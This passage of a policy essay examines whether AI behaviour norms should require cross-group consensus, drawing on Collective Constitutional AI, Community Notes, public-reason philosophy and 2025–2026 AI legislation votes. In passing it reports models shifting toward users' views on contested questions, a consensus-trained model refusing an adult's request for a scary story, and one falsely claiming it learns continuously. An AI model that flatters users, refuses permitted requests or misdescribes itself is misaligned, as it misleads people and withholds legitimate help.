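In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the criteria that the survey's participants had used to judge the answers. After removing unclear and irrelevant material, they had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and many of the criteria conflicted. One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to avoid moral or religious commentary, while others wanted it to include relevant Islamic context.

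To make a more coherent version, the researchers kept up to four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria per prompt. In the Senegal example, this removed both requests about religion but kept a request to mention gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this shorter version often reflects the dominant views among the participants. A developer could train a model on it more easily than on conflicting demands, but some minority views would be lost before training began.

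### Doing nothing or setting reasons aside

Under the consensus-only rule, a legislature does nothing when there is no consensus. *Does Public Reason Undermine Social Justice?* (Lister, 2011) contrasts this default with one under which the state may still act, but not for reasons that people disagree about.

Gaus applied the test of acceptability to the law itself, whereas Lister prefers to apply it to the reasons for a decision. On Lister's approach, legislators have to disregard any reason that some reasonable people cannot accept, but they may act on the remaining reasons even if people disagree about how to weigh them.

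The choice of default can determine whether a proposed ban on tailored political messages passes. If the default is inaction, one reasonable objection is enough to defeat the ban. If the default is to exclude divisive reasons, legislators cannot defend the ban by claiming that one party's religious beliefs are false, but they can argue that voters should be able to find out what a candidate is promising to other groups. If a majority finds this argument convincing, the ban can pass, even though some people who share the concern think free speech matters more.

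The clinic norm could pass the same way if a majority argued that users need accurate information about lawful medical care. An opponent with a religious objection would have to set that objection aside and argue about medical information. She might well find this more insulting than losing an open vote on abortion.

Lister acknowledges that each default has a drawback. A default of inaction makes it hard to justify redistributing wealth. Excluding reasons makes this easier, but also allows the state to promote some ideas about how to live. Smoking laws are an example, since people who all value health can disagree about how much pleasure to give up for it. By the same reasoning, a majority could limit the hours that adults spend with companion chatbots.

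Boettcher (2017) argues in *Coercion and the Subject Matter of Public Justification* that state inaction can sustain coercion too. This counts against a defense that supporters of the consensus-only rule might offer, that inaction at least keeps the state from interfering. If the state does not regulate employment or guarantee health care, workers may have to accept terms that they could otherwise refuse. Some citizens will see this as coercion that the state could have prevented, while others will see the regulations and taxes needed to prevent it as coercive. If either side can veto any arrangement it considers coercive, every system of property rights will be vetoed.

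The software that misjudges some applicants' accents raises the same problem. If the legislature makes no rule, an applicant has to let the software score her interview or give up her chance at the job. Boettcher points out that the employer is free to set these terms partly because the state enforces contracts and property rights by coercion.

Not everyone will call this pressure coercion, but Boettcher's criticism requires only that some reasonable citizens could. The criticism is more persuasive in some cases than others. On the account he prefers, a powerful agent coerces someone by using enforceable constraints to determine her will. An employer might do this to an applicant who badly needs work, but a chatbot that refuses to write a leaflet for a volunteer does not, because she can write it herself.

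### When user choice is enough

People can usually escape a company's policy more easily than a law. A user who dislikes how a chatbot answers can adjust it or try another, and developers take different approaches. *SpecEval* (2025) contrasts OpenAI's detailed guidelines with Anthropic's approach, which is to train its Claude models on a "constitution" of principles and try to give them traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Models also differed widely in how they handled political questions in The Washington Post's test. A company can reverse a bad policy in days, while repealing a statute can take years.

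But a company can drop a good policy just as quickly. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI had stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI did not need anyone's vote to do this, and users who objected could leave but not overrule it. It could likewise abandon its rule against tailored political messages in the middle of an election campaign.

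User choice is a good substitute for a common rule if the effects fall mainly on the person choosing, real alternatives exist, and somebody offers the setting. Three questions fare very differently:

| Question | Do the effects fall mainly on the user? | Do real alternatives exist? | Does OpenAI offer the setting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an adult get explicit fiction about invented characters? | Yes | Yes | Not as of October 2025 |
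| Can a user get only one side of the argument about abortion? | Disputed | Yes | Yes, on request |
| Can a campaigner get messages tailored to a group of voters? | No | Yes | No |

Explicit fiction is the easiest of the three to leave to users. An adult who can't get it from OpenAI can use another service or download a model and run it at home, so the missing setting is mostly an inconvenience. Sexual images of real people would not be so easy to leave to users, and children need separate treatment, but both exceptions have broad support.

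On abortion, OpenAI's rules allow a user to ask for the arguments she wants. But many people never change a default, and some won't know they can. People also disagree about whether the effects fall mainly on the user. Somebody who thinks a fetus is a person will say that the fetus has the most to lose from a persuasive answer. A defender of this approach can reply that books and websites already argue both sides and the law leaves readers to choose among them. That reply is strong as long as the chatbot makes the other side reasonably easy to find.

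User choice works worst for tailored political messages. The voters who receive them have no setting to change and may not know that other voters received different ones. A single company's refusal gives voters little protection, because a campaigner whom OpenAI turns away can go to a less strict developer. If voters need protection, it has to come from a rule that binds every developer or the campaigns themselves.

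The software that scores interviews has the same weakness. The employer chooses it, and the applicant bears the cost of its mistakes.

Alternatives can also be less varied than they look. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that asking people to choose between answers does not show developers some of the main ways people's values differ, because the answers are too alike. Simple instructions that made the answers more varied greatly improved the results. Developers can therefore reduce the similarity, but users have to rely on them to do it.

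### A chatbot that agrees with everyone

Giving each user the answers she prefers might satisfy everybody and still be bad for public debate. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that it hides disagreement. Models learn from people's ratings, which are often higher for answers that agree with the rater. As a result, an opponent of abortion and a supporter of abortion rights each get answers that lean their own way. Both views would be well represented across all the answers, but neither user would have come across the other's.

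Vishwarupe and colleagues want models to acknowledge the limits of any view they present and to point out when other reasonable views conflict with the user's. They also want models to change position only for a good reason, such as new evidence, and not because the user keeps insisting. They devised a score to distinguish these two kinds of change and tested it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (198 cases) and GPT-4o (100 cases). On questions about contested values, both models tended to move towards the user's view, and both scored poorly on their reasons for changing position.

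The test was small, and newer models may do better. Somebody also has to decide which reasons are good enough, and Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that people with different values will disagree about this. Their argument is more persuasive than their measurements because it identifies a harm that individual users have little reason to complain about, as they like the answers and may never notice what is missing.

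If a legislature responded by requiring chatbots to mention opposing views on contested subjects, someone would have to decide whether evolution or vaccine safety is contested. The requirement would also override users who asked for only one side, perhaps to prepare for a debate. OpenAI's rule that a chatbot may depart from objectivity only on explicit request seems a better compromise, since it at least makes users aware of their choice. But the rule works only if the model follows it, and the training that Vishwarupe and colleagues describe tends to make that less likely.

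### Government as a customer

Governments can influence AI behaviour without legislating, because they buy so much software. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Truth-seeking includes being accurate and acknowledging uncertainty. Under the neutrality standard, developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily find out about them.

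The order does not forbid anyone from making or using a particular chatbot. A developer can sell the government a separate version or not sell to it at all. The order also advises the government to hesitate to regulate models in the private market. But separate versions cost money to build and test, so a developer that wants federal contracts may prefer to change the product it sells to everyone. It is hard to tell whether this has happened, because developers change their models for many reasons at once.

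People also disagree about what counts as neutral. Trump's order singles out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a destructive ideology. Many Americans see at least some of the ideas behind that phrase as ordinary fairness and would consider removing them partisan. The president could therefore promote one side's view of a contested question without winning a vote in Congress, let alone the support of each main group.

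Defenders of the order can answer that every customer sets conditions, and that the government must choose some standard for the chatbots its own employees use. Boettcher discusses a relevant example from the philosopher Colin Bird, in which a state runs a voluntary lottery and spends the proceeds on promoting a disputed ideal of the good life. The state forces nobody, but citizens who reject the ideal can object that it is acting in their name.

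Boettcher agrees that the state owes these citizens a justification they could accept. He doesn't think a neighbourhood association would owe its members the same for spending money raised from games on programmes that some residents disliked. He argues that the state is different because people can't easily leave it and its spending decisions are part of a system that ultimately depends on force. By this reasoning, a private company may buy a chatbot that suits its owner's politics, but a government's standards for buying AI need the same kind of justification as its laws.

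If the consensus-only rule covered purchases, however, "otherwise do nothing" would be a poor instruction, because an agency that needs a chatbot has to buy one with some set of defaults. A more practical version would let officials choose on price, security and accuracy, and require broad support for any condition about political or moral views. Officials could still ask developers to disclose their standing instructions and test results. Trump's order already lets developers meet part of the neutrality standard this way, and people on both sides could use the disclosures to check a model's answers.

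## Can a measured test of agreement do the sorting?

A numerical test of agreement would leave less to the judgment of whoever sorts the questions. A legislature could show the text of each norm to a large sample of citizens, calculate a score from their answers, and treat the norm as contested if the score fell below a fixed cut-off. Researchers have used a test like this to choose principles for a chatbot, and the social media company X uses one to decide which corrections its users see under misleading posts.

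### The public's rules for a chatbot

In 2023, researchers from the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. They then trained a model on the winning rules and reported the results in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They also published the votes and calculations, so readers can see how much of the sorting the formula did.

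The sample matched American adults by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the survey company could not track. The researchers turned away anyone who had not recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot runs without this filter attracted a lot of spam. The filter was sensible for a trial, but a law on AI would also bind the people it excluded. The paper's text reports 1,002 participants, but a figure dividing them into two groups shows 708 and 386, a total of 1,094.

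Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's statements, and could add their own after 30 votes. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers cut the 1,127 statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they thought irrelevant, using criteria they had set in advance. For example, they removed the statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because training a model on principles does not give it a way to report anything. In a legislature, the same statement would be a serious proposal, and a moderator who removed it would keep a real question off the agenda.

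### Why 89% support can fail

Participants voted on Polis, an online platform that places people who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map, then divides the map into clusters, in this case two. Nobody had to draw up a list of religions or parties, so the method seems to avoid the argument about which groups deserve a veto.

The researchers scored each statement by its group-aware consensus, which is the estimated share of each group that agrees, multiplied together:

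score = (share agreeing in group 1) × (share agreeing in group 2) × …

The score is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if nobody in one of the groups does. A "pass" lowers it as much as a "disagree". The lowest-scoring statement that made it into the model's rules had a score of 0.723. With the two groups in the paper and invented levels of support, the results are:

| Larger group (708) | Smaller group (386) | Overall support | Score | Reaches 0.723? |
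|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 72% | 89% | 0.706 | No |
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.740 | Yes |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.640 | No |

The first statement has more supporters than the second but fails because too many of its opponents are in one group. No share can exceed 100%, so a statement needs at least 72.3% support in every group to pass. This makes it a strict test of cross-group support. All three statements would pass if the law instead required support from two-thirds of the population and 60% of each group.

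The score also depends on the number of groups. If four groups each give a statement 86% support, it scores 0.547. To reach 0.723, it would need about 92% support from each of four groups, or about 97% from each of ten. Even the ban on sexual images of real people could fail. It scores 0.774 using YouGov's figures for Democrats (89%) and Republicans (87%), but 0.681 if independents (88%) are added as a third group. A legislature could avoid this by taking the square root of the product for two groups, the cube root for three, and so on, which gives a kind of average. The ban would then score 0.88 with or without independents.

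Software that finds the groups itself may miss the ones that matter. Suppose that 109 of the 1,094 participants, about a tenth, belong to a religious minority and reject a statement that everybody else accepts. If the software puts them all in the smaller group, support there is 72% and the score is 0.718, so they narrowly block the statement. The statement passes if they are all in the larger group, with a score of 0.846, or spread evenly across both, with a score of about 0.81. Whether the minority can block the statement depends on how its members voted on dozens of others.

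The scores are also less precise than three decimal places suggest. Even if all 38,252 votes went to the 275 surviving statements, each statement would have received only about 139 on average, with roughly 50 from the smaller group. If 36 of those 50 people and 98% of the larger group support a statement, one more supporter in the smaller group raises its score from 0.706 to 0.725, and it passes. A legislature could reduce this problem by asking more people about fewer norms.

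The researchers set the cut-off to match Anthropic's existing list of principles for its Claude models, in which they counted 95 separate ideas. They took the public's statements in order of score until they had 95 ideas too. This made training more likely to work and the comparison between the two models fairer, though the researchers acknowledge that there was no "true" reference point for the threshold. The choice was reasonable for an experiment, but if Anthropic's list had been longer, the public would have appeared to agree on more.

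### The product and the minimum

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) instead ranks statements by their support in whichever group liked them least, a measure called max-min agreement. This puts a statement with 80% support in both groups above one with 98% and 72%, because 80 is more than 72. The product reverses the order, because 0.98 × 0.72 is 0.706 and 0.80 × 0.80 is only 0.640. Unlike the minimum, the product lets enthusiasm in one group make up for some reluctance in another.

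Konya and colleagues point out that their measure ignores the size of the groups and that the least favourable group determines the whole result. They therefore suggest a more flexible one, a weighted average in which each group's support has the weight

e^(α(*b* − *a*)) × *s*^β

where *a* is support in that group, *b* is support in the least favourable group and *s* is the group's share of the population. With α at 0 and β at 1, this gives ordinary overall support. As α rises, the least favourable group counts for more, and with β at 0 the result approaches max-min agreement.

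Somebody still has to choose α and β. If β is 0 and support is written as a fraction, the statement with 98% and 72% support ranks above the one with 80% in both groups when α is below about 3.1, and below it when α is higher. Facts about the voters can't determine which value is right, and Konya and colleagues call the choice of measure an open question whose answer may depend on the situation.

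Their project also produced some of the best evidence for measuring agreement. They ran it three times with Americans to write guidelines on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. Each run took about two weeks, involved at least 1,500 people and cost around $10,000. In the final votes, overall support for the guidelines was between 75% and 81%, and support was at least 70% in every age, gender, religious, racial, educational and party group. The vaccine guidelines had the support of 87% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans. Without a measurement, an official who knew how much the parties argue about vaccines might well have declared the subject contested.

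Participants were more excited about AI than Americans in general, and only 7% were Hispanic, compared with 19% in the census. Parts of a document can also be less popular than the whole. The medical guidelines had 75% support, but three of their eleven clauses had less than two-thirds, including one on offering scientific information rather than a diagnosis. A legislature that required two-thirds support for each clause would have had to drop all three.

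### Choices that the formulas left to people

In both projects, the formula ranked statements, and people did most of the remaining work. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, the researchers combined similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions to the model. Nobody had voted on the final wording of many of the 75 resulting principles. For example, one principle against racism and sexism merged three statements that each had their own score.

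In the other project, the organisers wrote the teaching material and the questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 then drafted clauses from the answers that ranked highest on max-min agreement. It typically produced 30 to 40 clauses, from which the organisers picked 7 to 15, and experts from their personal networks suggested changes. Konya and colleagues warn that biased or ignorant organisers could damage the legitimacy of the process. The final vote was a useful safeguard because about 1,000 new participants judged the finished text, but they could not approve clauses that the organisers had already dropped.

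A legislature that adopted either formula would still have to decide whom to ask, how to word each norm, how to form the groups, which measure to use, where to put the cut-off and what to do about norms that fail. It could settle most of these once for all norms, but it would have to decide the wording norm by norm, and a more general wording would usually score higher.

### Subjects without a rule

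*Collective Constitutional AI* gives examples of the statements it left out. Four had little support overall: that AI should not be trained on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion, that it should not give advice, that it should be an ordained minister, and that it should have emotions. Two others were left out because the groups disagreed about them. One put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other put individual liberty and personal responsibility above collective welfare.

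The last two were among the 21 starting statements that the researchers wrote themselves. Their starting statements on free speech, democracy and the needs of marginalised communities are also missing from the final 75 principles. As a result, the principles barely address some of the oldest disagreements in politics.

Users could still ask about subjects on which the groups disagreed, such as whether a government should close churches during an epidemic, and the model had to respond somehow. In a test based on opinion surveys, the model trained on the public's principles seems to have declined more often than the one trained on Anthropic's. The public model's answers were also 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this happened because the public had agreed on principles that require impartiality.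 If so, a norm that both groups accepted determined how the model handled the subjects they disagreed on.

The same principles had nearly the opposite effect on questions of evidence. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's principles explained why it was real, while the other model said it had no view. So an agreed norm of impartiality may lead a model to answer clearly on some controversial subjects and decline to take a position on others, and the model has to judge which is which.

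People can also agree on a principle without wanting its consequences. One of the 75 principles was that the model should prefer the response that was "least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model refused. Neither group of voters is likely to have wanted to stop adults from reading ghost stories. A legislature that enacted this principle because of its high score would be banning something that almost nobody minds.

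Some of the agreed principles also conflict. One favoured responses that show learning and improvement, and others required honesty. When the researchers asked the model whether it could learn new things, it answered that it learns continuously and becomes smarter with more data. The other model answered, more accurately, that its knowledge came from its initial training. The researchers had not asked voters which principle should take priority, and they say that such choices need much more human input.

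These problems support a wider criticism of public-input projects that look for consensus. The organisers keep what people agree on and discard the disagreements, although developers most need guidance where people disagree. They may then present the result as evidence of common ground. *Collective Constitutional AI* suggests that public participation "could potentially transcend partisan divides", but more than half of the 275 statements scored below the cut-off. In its 2025 survey, OpenAI looked for disagreements instead, but it decided for itself which ones to act on.

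Konya and colleagues admit that their process does not directly settle what to do when there is no consensus and somebody has to decide. They suggest, among other things, counting how many people approve of each option, which is close to majority rule. Waldron could fairly ask why a society should use one procedure for questions on which people agree and then fall back on majority rule, the procedure he defends, for the rest.

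A defender of the consensus-only rule can reply that these projects had to produce a complete set of instructions, while a legislature can leave gaps. This reply works for many subjects, but not for the chatbots that a government runs or buys.

### Bridging in place of majority rule

X applies a test of cross-group agreement on a much larger scale in its Community Notes programme. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and the public sees only the notes that pass the test.

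At first, a note needed a high enough share of favourable ratings. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) models this share as 84%, a very demanding supermajority, although the system has been called "majority rule". In March 2022 the company, then called Twitter, announced that it had replaced this system with a bridging algorithm, which selects notes that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful.

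The algorithm treats each rating as a sum:

rating = average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Raters' positions come from their past ratings, so people who rate notes alike end up on the same side of zero. In the basic version, a note passes if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40.

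To see how this differs from a supermajority rule, suppose that the average is 0.5, that 90 raters have a position of +1 and 10 have a position of −1, and that nobody is more lenient than anybody else. If all 100 rate a note helpful, its helpfulness is 0.5 and it passes. If the 90 rate it helpful and the 10 do not, it has 90% support and would have passed the old rule. But a helpfulness of 0 and a note position of 0.5 now account for every rating exactly, so the note fails. The algorithm attributes the approval of the 90 entirely to the side they are on. (The real system also pulls estimates towards zero when there are few ratings.)

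Bertani and colleagues compared the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it. A measure of how neatly contributors divided into two opposing camps fell from 0.740 to 0.649. But the share of clearly negative relationships, in which one contributor mostly rated another's notes unhelpful, rose from 32% to 39%. The new algorithm also left more notes without a verdict than the old rule did.

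The switch may not have caused these changes, because the number of raters more than doubled over the same period. But polarisation also fell among people who were active both before and after the switch, which makes it less likely that new raters explain all of the changes.

Bertani and colleagues also suggest that the notes may have improved, but their evidence is weak. Independent evaluators scored the later notes higher on average (28.8 compared with 15.5), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). The evaluators also judged a random sample of all the notes written, whether or not they had passed, so their scores cannot show whether the bridging algorithm selects better notes than the old rule did.

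### Fraud and elections

Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, analysed 2.3 million notes from data that X released in June 2026. About 11% of the notes had passed, but the share varied widely by topic:

| Topic | Notes that passed |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| Cryptocurrency | 22.2% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| COVID-19 and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
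| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

Raters on both sides can recognise a fake giveaway, but they disagree about what is misleading in a post about an election or the war in Gaza. The figures are rough, because Andreou and Sirivianos assigned topics by English keywords, which matched only 21% of the notes. A few prolific note writers may also affect the figures. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) describes an apparently automated account that had written 33,186 notes, consistently about cryptocurrency scams and impersonation.

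Mohammadi and colleagues found that in the programme's first four years, only 13.55% of posts with a proposed note ever had one that passed and was shown to the public. The post with the most notes, in which Donald Trump shared his police mugshot, had 90, and none had passed. Notes that did pass took 26 hours on average. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), since updated with data to June 2026, reports that about 10% of notes pass and that the share has broadly declined since May 2024.

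A note can fail even if nobody disagrees with it. Some notes fail because they are wrong or unnecessary, and others because they never receive enough ratings. Only 7.8% of notes in Greek passed, for example, but Andreou and Sirivianos found that the gap disappeared when they adjusted for the number of ratings each note received. Many failed notes are not evidence of a contested question, so a legislature would need to separate norms that people reject from norms that too few people have considered.

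The choice of groups also matters. X's algorithm places people on a single line that runs roughly from the political left to the right. Andreou and Sirivianos found that adding a second line, which they interpret as trust in institutions, made their predictions of people's ratings more accurate. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, 71.5% of those that divided people least on the second line passed, compared with 11.7% of those that divided people most. Because X's algorithm uses only one line, it scores these last notes simply as less helpful, even though people at one end of the second line support them.

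Andreou and Sirivianos do not claim that X should show these notes. They leave open whether to require agreement on both lines, which would be stricter than the present rule, or on either, which would be more permissive. A legislature that grouped citizens only by party would face the same problem. If people who distrust public health agencies belonged to both parties, their opposition to a norm for AI answers about vaccines would look like scattered dissent.

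### From notes to laws

The figures from Community Notes cannot predict how many AI norms would pass a test of agreement. Raters are volunteers who can rate as many notes as they like, and the most active tenth cast 61.5% of all ratings, whereas each citizen in a survey would answer once. New contributors also earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual result. Alimohammadi and colleagues, whose work Andreou and Sirivianos summarise, argue that moderation by consensus pushes raters from minorities towards the majority's view. An anonymous survey would put much less pressure on them to conform.

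A law may also justify a more demanding test because it forbids or requires something, whereas a note adds information that readers can ignore. Speed matters more for notes because half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours, according to an estimate cited by Bertani and colleagues. A legislature can usually wait longer, although someone who needs protection from a harmful AI system may not be able to.

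The differences between topics are more likely to carry over, because they seem to come from what people disagree about rather than how X runs the programme. A legislature using such a test would probably find it easy to pass norms against AI fraud and hard to pass norms on what chatbots say about elections or wars. Defenders would regard that as the right result. Critics can point out that some of the failed notes were correct. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 American presidential election never reached the public, according to Mohammadi and colleagues. That estimate depends on how the group judged accuracy. Still, a sound norm can divide people, and a measure of agreement cannot distinguish it from one that divides people because it is bad.

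Community Notes also offers some evidence on whether failure discourages people from trying, as unanimity may have discouraged the school administrators in Springdale. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared first-time authors whose notes scored just above the 0.40 threshold with those whose notes scored just below it. They found no clear effect of passing on whether people wrote again. Of about 134,500 first-time authors, roughly 96,000 wrote another note. But writing a note takes much less effort than campaigning for a law, so the advocates of a failed norm might give up sooner.

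### Choices that outsiders can check

A defender can accept that people make all these choices and still prefer a formula to an official's judgement. If the legislature publishes the formula, the groups, the cut-off and the votes, anyone can repeat the calculation and see whether a different choice would have changed the result. Nobody can do that with a committee chair's private opinion that a question is too divisive.

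Publishing the details of a test has already let outsiders check it to some extent. X publishes its code and data, so Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues could recalculate the scores. They found that every note that had passed scored at least 0.40. Andreou and Sirivianos used the same public data to discover the second line of disagreement. The cut-off of 0.723 is open to criticism only because the researchers explained where it came from.

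But checking requires computing power and good records. Recalculating the scores took high-performance computers. X keeps only its latest data release, and between 14 June and 5 July 2026 the number of usable ratings fell from 212.9 million to 55.7 million, so Andreou and Sirivianos can no longer repeat their full analysis. Outsiders who find a fault also cannot correct it themselves, because X decides whether to change the algorithm. A legislature could do better by archiving every vote permanently and letting a court order a recalculation.

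Publishing a formula also helps people who want to manipulate it. Mohammadi and colleagues describe simulations by Truong and colleagues in which even a small share of biased or careless raters could keep helpful notes from passing. If a legislature's software formed groups from people's votes, a party could tell its supporters to vote alike on many minor norms, so that the software counted them as a separate group that could block major ones. A random sample would make this harder, because the party would not know whom to instruct.

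The legislature could also calculate the minimum and an average that does not depend on the number of groups, then repeat both calculations with people grouped by party, sex, religion and region. A norm that passed every time would count as agreed, and one that failed every time as contested. For a norm with mixed results, such as the one against "undressed" images, somebody would have to decide which grouping matters more and defend that decision in public.

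## What legislatures have agreed on and what they have left open

No legislature has adopted the consensus-only rule, but several have passed AI laws with large majorities in every main party. Their votes in 2025 and 2026 are only a rough guide to what the rule would allow, because legislators vote on whole bills, often follow party leaders, and never vote on bills that a committee holds back.

### The votes by party

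The US House figures below come from the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of April 28, 2025* (2025) and *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of June 29, 2026* (2026). The Senate vote total comes from the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Insurance Journal (2025) identifies the one senator who voted against striking the moratorium as Thom Tillis, a Republican.

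| Measure | What it governs | Vote | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (US) | Publishing sexual images of real people without consent, including AI-made images | House: Republicans 207–2, Democrats 202–0. Senate: no objection | Law since May 2025 |
| Amendment against a moratorium on state AI laws (US) | Whether states may regulate AI | Senate: Republicans 52–1, Democrats and independents 47–0 | Senate removed the moratorium in July 2025 |
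| KIDS Act (US) | Online safety for minors, including a duty on chatbots to disclose that they are AI | House: Republicans 162–32, Democrats 104–85 | Passed the House in June 2026 |
| SB 243 (California) | Companion chatbots: disclosure that they are AI, and a protocol on suicide | State record lists names, not parties | In force since January 2026 |
| EU bans | AI systems that make intimate images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | Parliament and Council approved them as part of a package | In force since 2 December 2026 |
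| HB 286 (Utah) | Large developers' plans for public safety and child protection | House committee: nobody against | Sponsor withdrew it in 2026 |
| HB 524 (Ohio) | AI content that encourages self-harm or violence | No vote | Still in committee after the November 2026 election |

Not all of these are AI behaviour norms. The Take It Down Act applies to people who publish images and to platforms that host them, whereas the European bans apply to the AI systems themselves. The Utah bill was mostly about what developers must report, which the consensus-only rule does not cover, but how it failed is relevant to bills the rule does cover.

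Legislatures keep returning to the same few subjects: sexual images, children, suicide, and whether people know they are talking to a machine. When Utah's HB 286 stalled, Utah News Dispatch reported that state bills on non-consensual deepfakes and on chatbots that simulate relationships were still advancing. New York's 2025 budget included rules for companion chatbots that, like California's, cover disclosure and suicide. Most of these cases involve an identifiable victim, often a child, whom people in any party can sympathise with. Polls also found Democrats and Republicans only two percentage points apart on the general ideas of banning sexual images made without consent and labelling deepfakes.

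None of the seven measures would prescribe what a chatbot says about abortion, an election or a war. Similarly, notes on X about scams passed far more often than notes about elections or Gaza. Defenders of the consensus-only rule would predict roughly this pattern, although a list of bills leaves out any that were never drafted.

### What a large majority can hide

The KIDS Act won 69.5% of the votes in the House, which passed it under a fast-track procedure that requires two-thirds. But only 55% of the Democrats who voted were in favour, compared with 84% of the Republicans. If the consensus-only rule required 60% of each party, the bill would have failed by ten Democratic votes. (The two parties' yes votes add up to 266, so the remaining one presumably came from an independent.)

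The chatbot rule was probably not why 85 Democrats opposed the package, and many of them might have supported the rule on its own. According to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026), critics objected that the bill left out a duty for platforms to design their products with children's safety in mind, and that its age checks would make people hand over more personal information. A bipartisan group of 44 state attorneys general warned that the bill could limit their power to enforce stronger state protections. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, cited their warning when she voted against it.

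The bill also shows that bargaining can widen support. An earlier version had advanced along party lines before the committee's leading Republican and Democrat negotiated a compromise. But the House and Senate each passed a different child online safety bill by a supermajority. The Senate's bill, which passed 91 to 3 in 2024, included the duty that the House left out. *Kids' safety package wins House approval* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), a news report on the House Democrat's website, described the House package's chances of becoming law as dim.

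In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years. This vote is also weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. According to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*, he complained that left-wing groups wanted to use state rules to "mandate woke AI".

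Other senators had their own reasons. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, wanted to preserve state consumer protection laws while Congress worked on a federal framework. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, told MeriTalk that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own protections for children and privacy, so she might accept preemption later. PBS reported that most Republican governors also opposed the moratorium. These opponents agreed on how the Senate should vote, but not on a principle about who should regulate AI. Five months after the vote, President Trump tried to restrain state AI laws by executive order.

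### Objections to the Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act comes closest to the kind of law defenders of the consensus-only rule have in mind. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in June 2024, and The 19th (2025) reported that the Senate passed it twice before the House approved it. The Senate did so without a recorded vote, a procedure any senator can stop by objecting. Because this procedure doesn't require anyone to vote yes, Senate passage is weaker evidence of support than the House's 409 to 2 vote.

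The Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump's Desk* describes the act's two main parts. One makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, whether or not AI made them. The other requires social media and similar sites to remove such images within 48 hours of notice from a victim.

Most of the objections were to the removal rule. If somebody reports a picture that the person in it agreed to publish, the site has two days to decide and may have no way to find out who is telling the truth. Removing the picture is safer for the site, because the act protects it from being sued for removing lawful material in good faith, while wrongly leaving an image up risks enforcement by the government. The person complaining must state a good-faith belief that there was no consent, but the act sets no specific penalty for a false complaint.

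Free-speech campaigners feared that powerful people would use this to remove lawful speech they disliked. Trump gave them a reason to worry in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the law himself because nobody was treated worse online than him. Thomas Massie, one of the two Republicans who voted no, called the bill "ripe for abuse" (Caldwell, 2025, *House OKs Anti-'Revenge Porn' Bill Backed by Melania Trump*). Encryption advocates also objected (Privacy Daily, 2025, *House Passes Take It Down Act on Near-Unanimous Vote Despite Privacy Concerns*). A messaging service that cannot read its users' messages may be unable to find a reported image without weakening its encryption.

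These were predictions, not evidence of the law's effects. Victims have a strong case for a short deadline, because people can copy an image many times in two days. But if the critics are right, the burden will fall mostly on people who publish lawful sexual material, such as adult performers and sex educators, and on journalists and satirists whose work somebody powerful wants to remove. These groups are a small part of either party, so a test that measures support by party does not protect them.

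Many of these people may agree with most of the public that non-consensual images should be banned and still object to the removal procedure. A penalty for false complaints might have answered part of their objection without weakening the ban, but the sponsors had 409 votes and little need to compromise.

### Utah and the White House memo

Utah's HB 286, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026), would have required developers of the most computationally demanding models to publish and follow plans for public safety and child protection. Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of the state House, wrote the bill. Nobody on its House committee opposed it, but it never reached a floor vote.

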